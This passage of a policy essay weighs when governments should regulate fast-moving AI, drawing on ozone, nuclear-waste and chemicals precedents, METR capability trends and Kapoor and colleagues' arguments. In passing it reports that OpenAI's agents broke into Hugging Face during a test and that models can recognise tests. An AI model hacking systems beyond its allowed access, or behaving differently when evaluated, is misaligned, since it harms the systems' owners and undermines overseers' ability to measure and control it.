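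The speed of AI progress makes these problems worse. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (METR, 2026) estimates that the length of tasks, largely in software, that AI can complete half the time is doubling about every 3.6 months. If that continued, it would grow tenfold in a year and about 10,000-fold in the four years between ozone-style reviews. Four years is short compared with the 43 that Finland took to get from its timetable to an operating licence.

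Even a yearly report soon goes out of date. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues wrote that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that would take a person about half an hour. By November, METR reported tasks of up to 27 hours. Comparing the two figures overstates the progress, because METR counts tasks that a model completes only half the time, but a government relying on the February figure would still have been badly misinformed. In *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, Makrehchi (2025) suspects that traditional treaties may be too slow for AI.

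### What makes AI easier to control

Other differences favour action. Frontier AI has few producers, as CFCs did. Twenty companies signed the Seoul commitments, and only six joined Trump's accord in September. A government can therefore know whom to regulate. But Makrehchi points out that AI spreads cheaply once developers release a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, so having few producers helps more in controlling the newest models than older ones that anyone can download.

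Some of the harm from AI also occurs while current politicians are still in office. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, members of Congress demanded urgent action within weeks, according to Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) in *AISN #79*, a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety. No politician had a similar reason to hurry over spent fuel in a cask. This incentive applies mainly to hazards that have already begun to cause damage, such as hacking. A loss of control that nobody has yet experienced is closer to nuclear waste, because it puts less immediate pressure on politicians to act.

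AI companies also admit much more than the chemical companies did. DuPont called the case against CFCs unproven, and 3M withheld evidence about PFAS. *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*, given in September, says that the companies building the most powerful systems acknowledge catastrophic risks but "offer no convincing technical solutions". These admissions make it harder for a government to dismiss the hazard as imaginary, though they don't show how likely a catastrophe is.

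The speed of AI development has one political advantage. If the most dangerous period lasts only a few years, a safety measure may have to survive only one or two elections. A programme with a 10 per cent risk of cancellation in each term of office has an 81 per cent chance of surviving two terms, but a 35 per cent chance of surviving ten. The advantage disappears if the controls have to be permanent.

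### The case against fixing rules early

Early rules can be wrong and still be hard to remove. The 1987 law that chose Yucca Mountain still prevents the US government from building a repository anywhere else. The American chemicals law of 1976 made it so difficult to restrict existing products that Congress relaxed the law's requirements forty years later. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" for AI, in which a government that acts too early may entrench measures that don't work, while one that waits for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm.

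AI has already changed in ways that could make a badly written rule ineffective. Bengio and colleagues report that improvements increasingly come from techniques applied after a model's initial training, including using more computing power for each answer. A law based only on the computing power used in initial training would miss much of this progress.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society. They think the pace of that transformation will depend more on people and organisations than on what models can do. For example, a new drug still needs clinical trials, however quickly AI discovers it. They concede that slowing change can provide valuable time, but they object to preserving existing arrangements for their own sake, citing the resistance to self-driving cars.

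Kapoor and colleagues' position gives some support to opponents of early legislation, though they do not directly oppose it themselves. If society changes slowly, governments have more time to learn before they commit themselves. And if capable models will be widely available anyway, as Kapoor and colleagues expect, rules designed to contain those models may fail. The researchers would put more effort into resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from harm.

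The main weakness of this argument is that organisations delay the benefits of AI more than they delay attacks. A hospital has to change its procedures before it can use a new model, but a criminal can use one without anyone's approval. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, before any customer had adopted them.

The time available may also be shorter than Kapoor and colleagues expect. In their tests, expert reviewers rejected the papers that AI agents produced, and Kapoor and colleagues take this as a sign that agents cannot yet do open-ended research. Ten days after they published, METR reported that models were also improving on tasks that are hard to score. A less useful reply is *AI is Not Normal Technology*, by oliviahelens, which suggests that an earlier essay by Narayanan and Kapoor is popular mainly because people would like it to be true. Even if true, that doesn't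 make the essay wrong.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* makes a stronger case for acting early, warning that governments may not get clear evidence until it is too late to act on it. Waiting for research makes sense only if an answer is likely to come in time, which is less likely when models can recognise tests and change every few months. But this argument shows only that waiting is risky, and governments still have to work out which rule would be effective.

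Waiting can also commit society to a course that is hard to change. AI companies are signing long contracts for computing power, and each year of growth gives more investors, customers and armed forces a reason to oppose limits.

Some rules would also do more harm than others if they proved mistaken. A duty to report incidents or admit outside testers imposes little burden, and a government can drop it if it proves useless. A cap on computing could sacrifice large benefits, so it needs better evidence and a reliable way to revise it. Legislators could make a bad threshold less likely to become entrenched by putting the duty to test models in a statute and letting a regulator update the technical details. The ozone treaty's adjustment procedure works in much the same way for chemicals.
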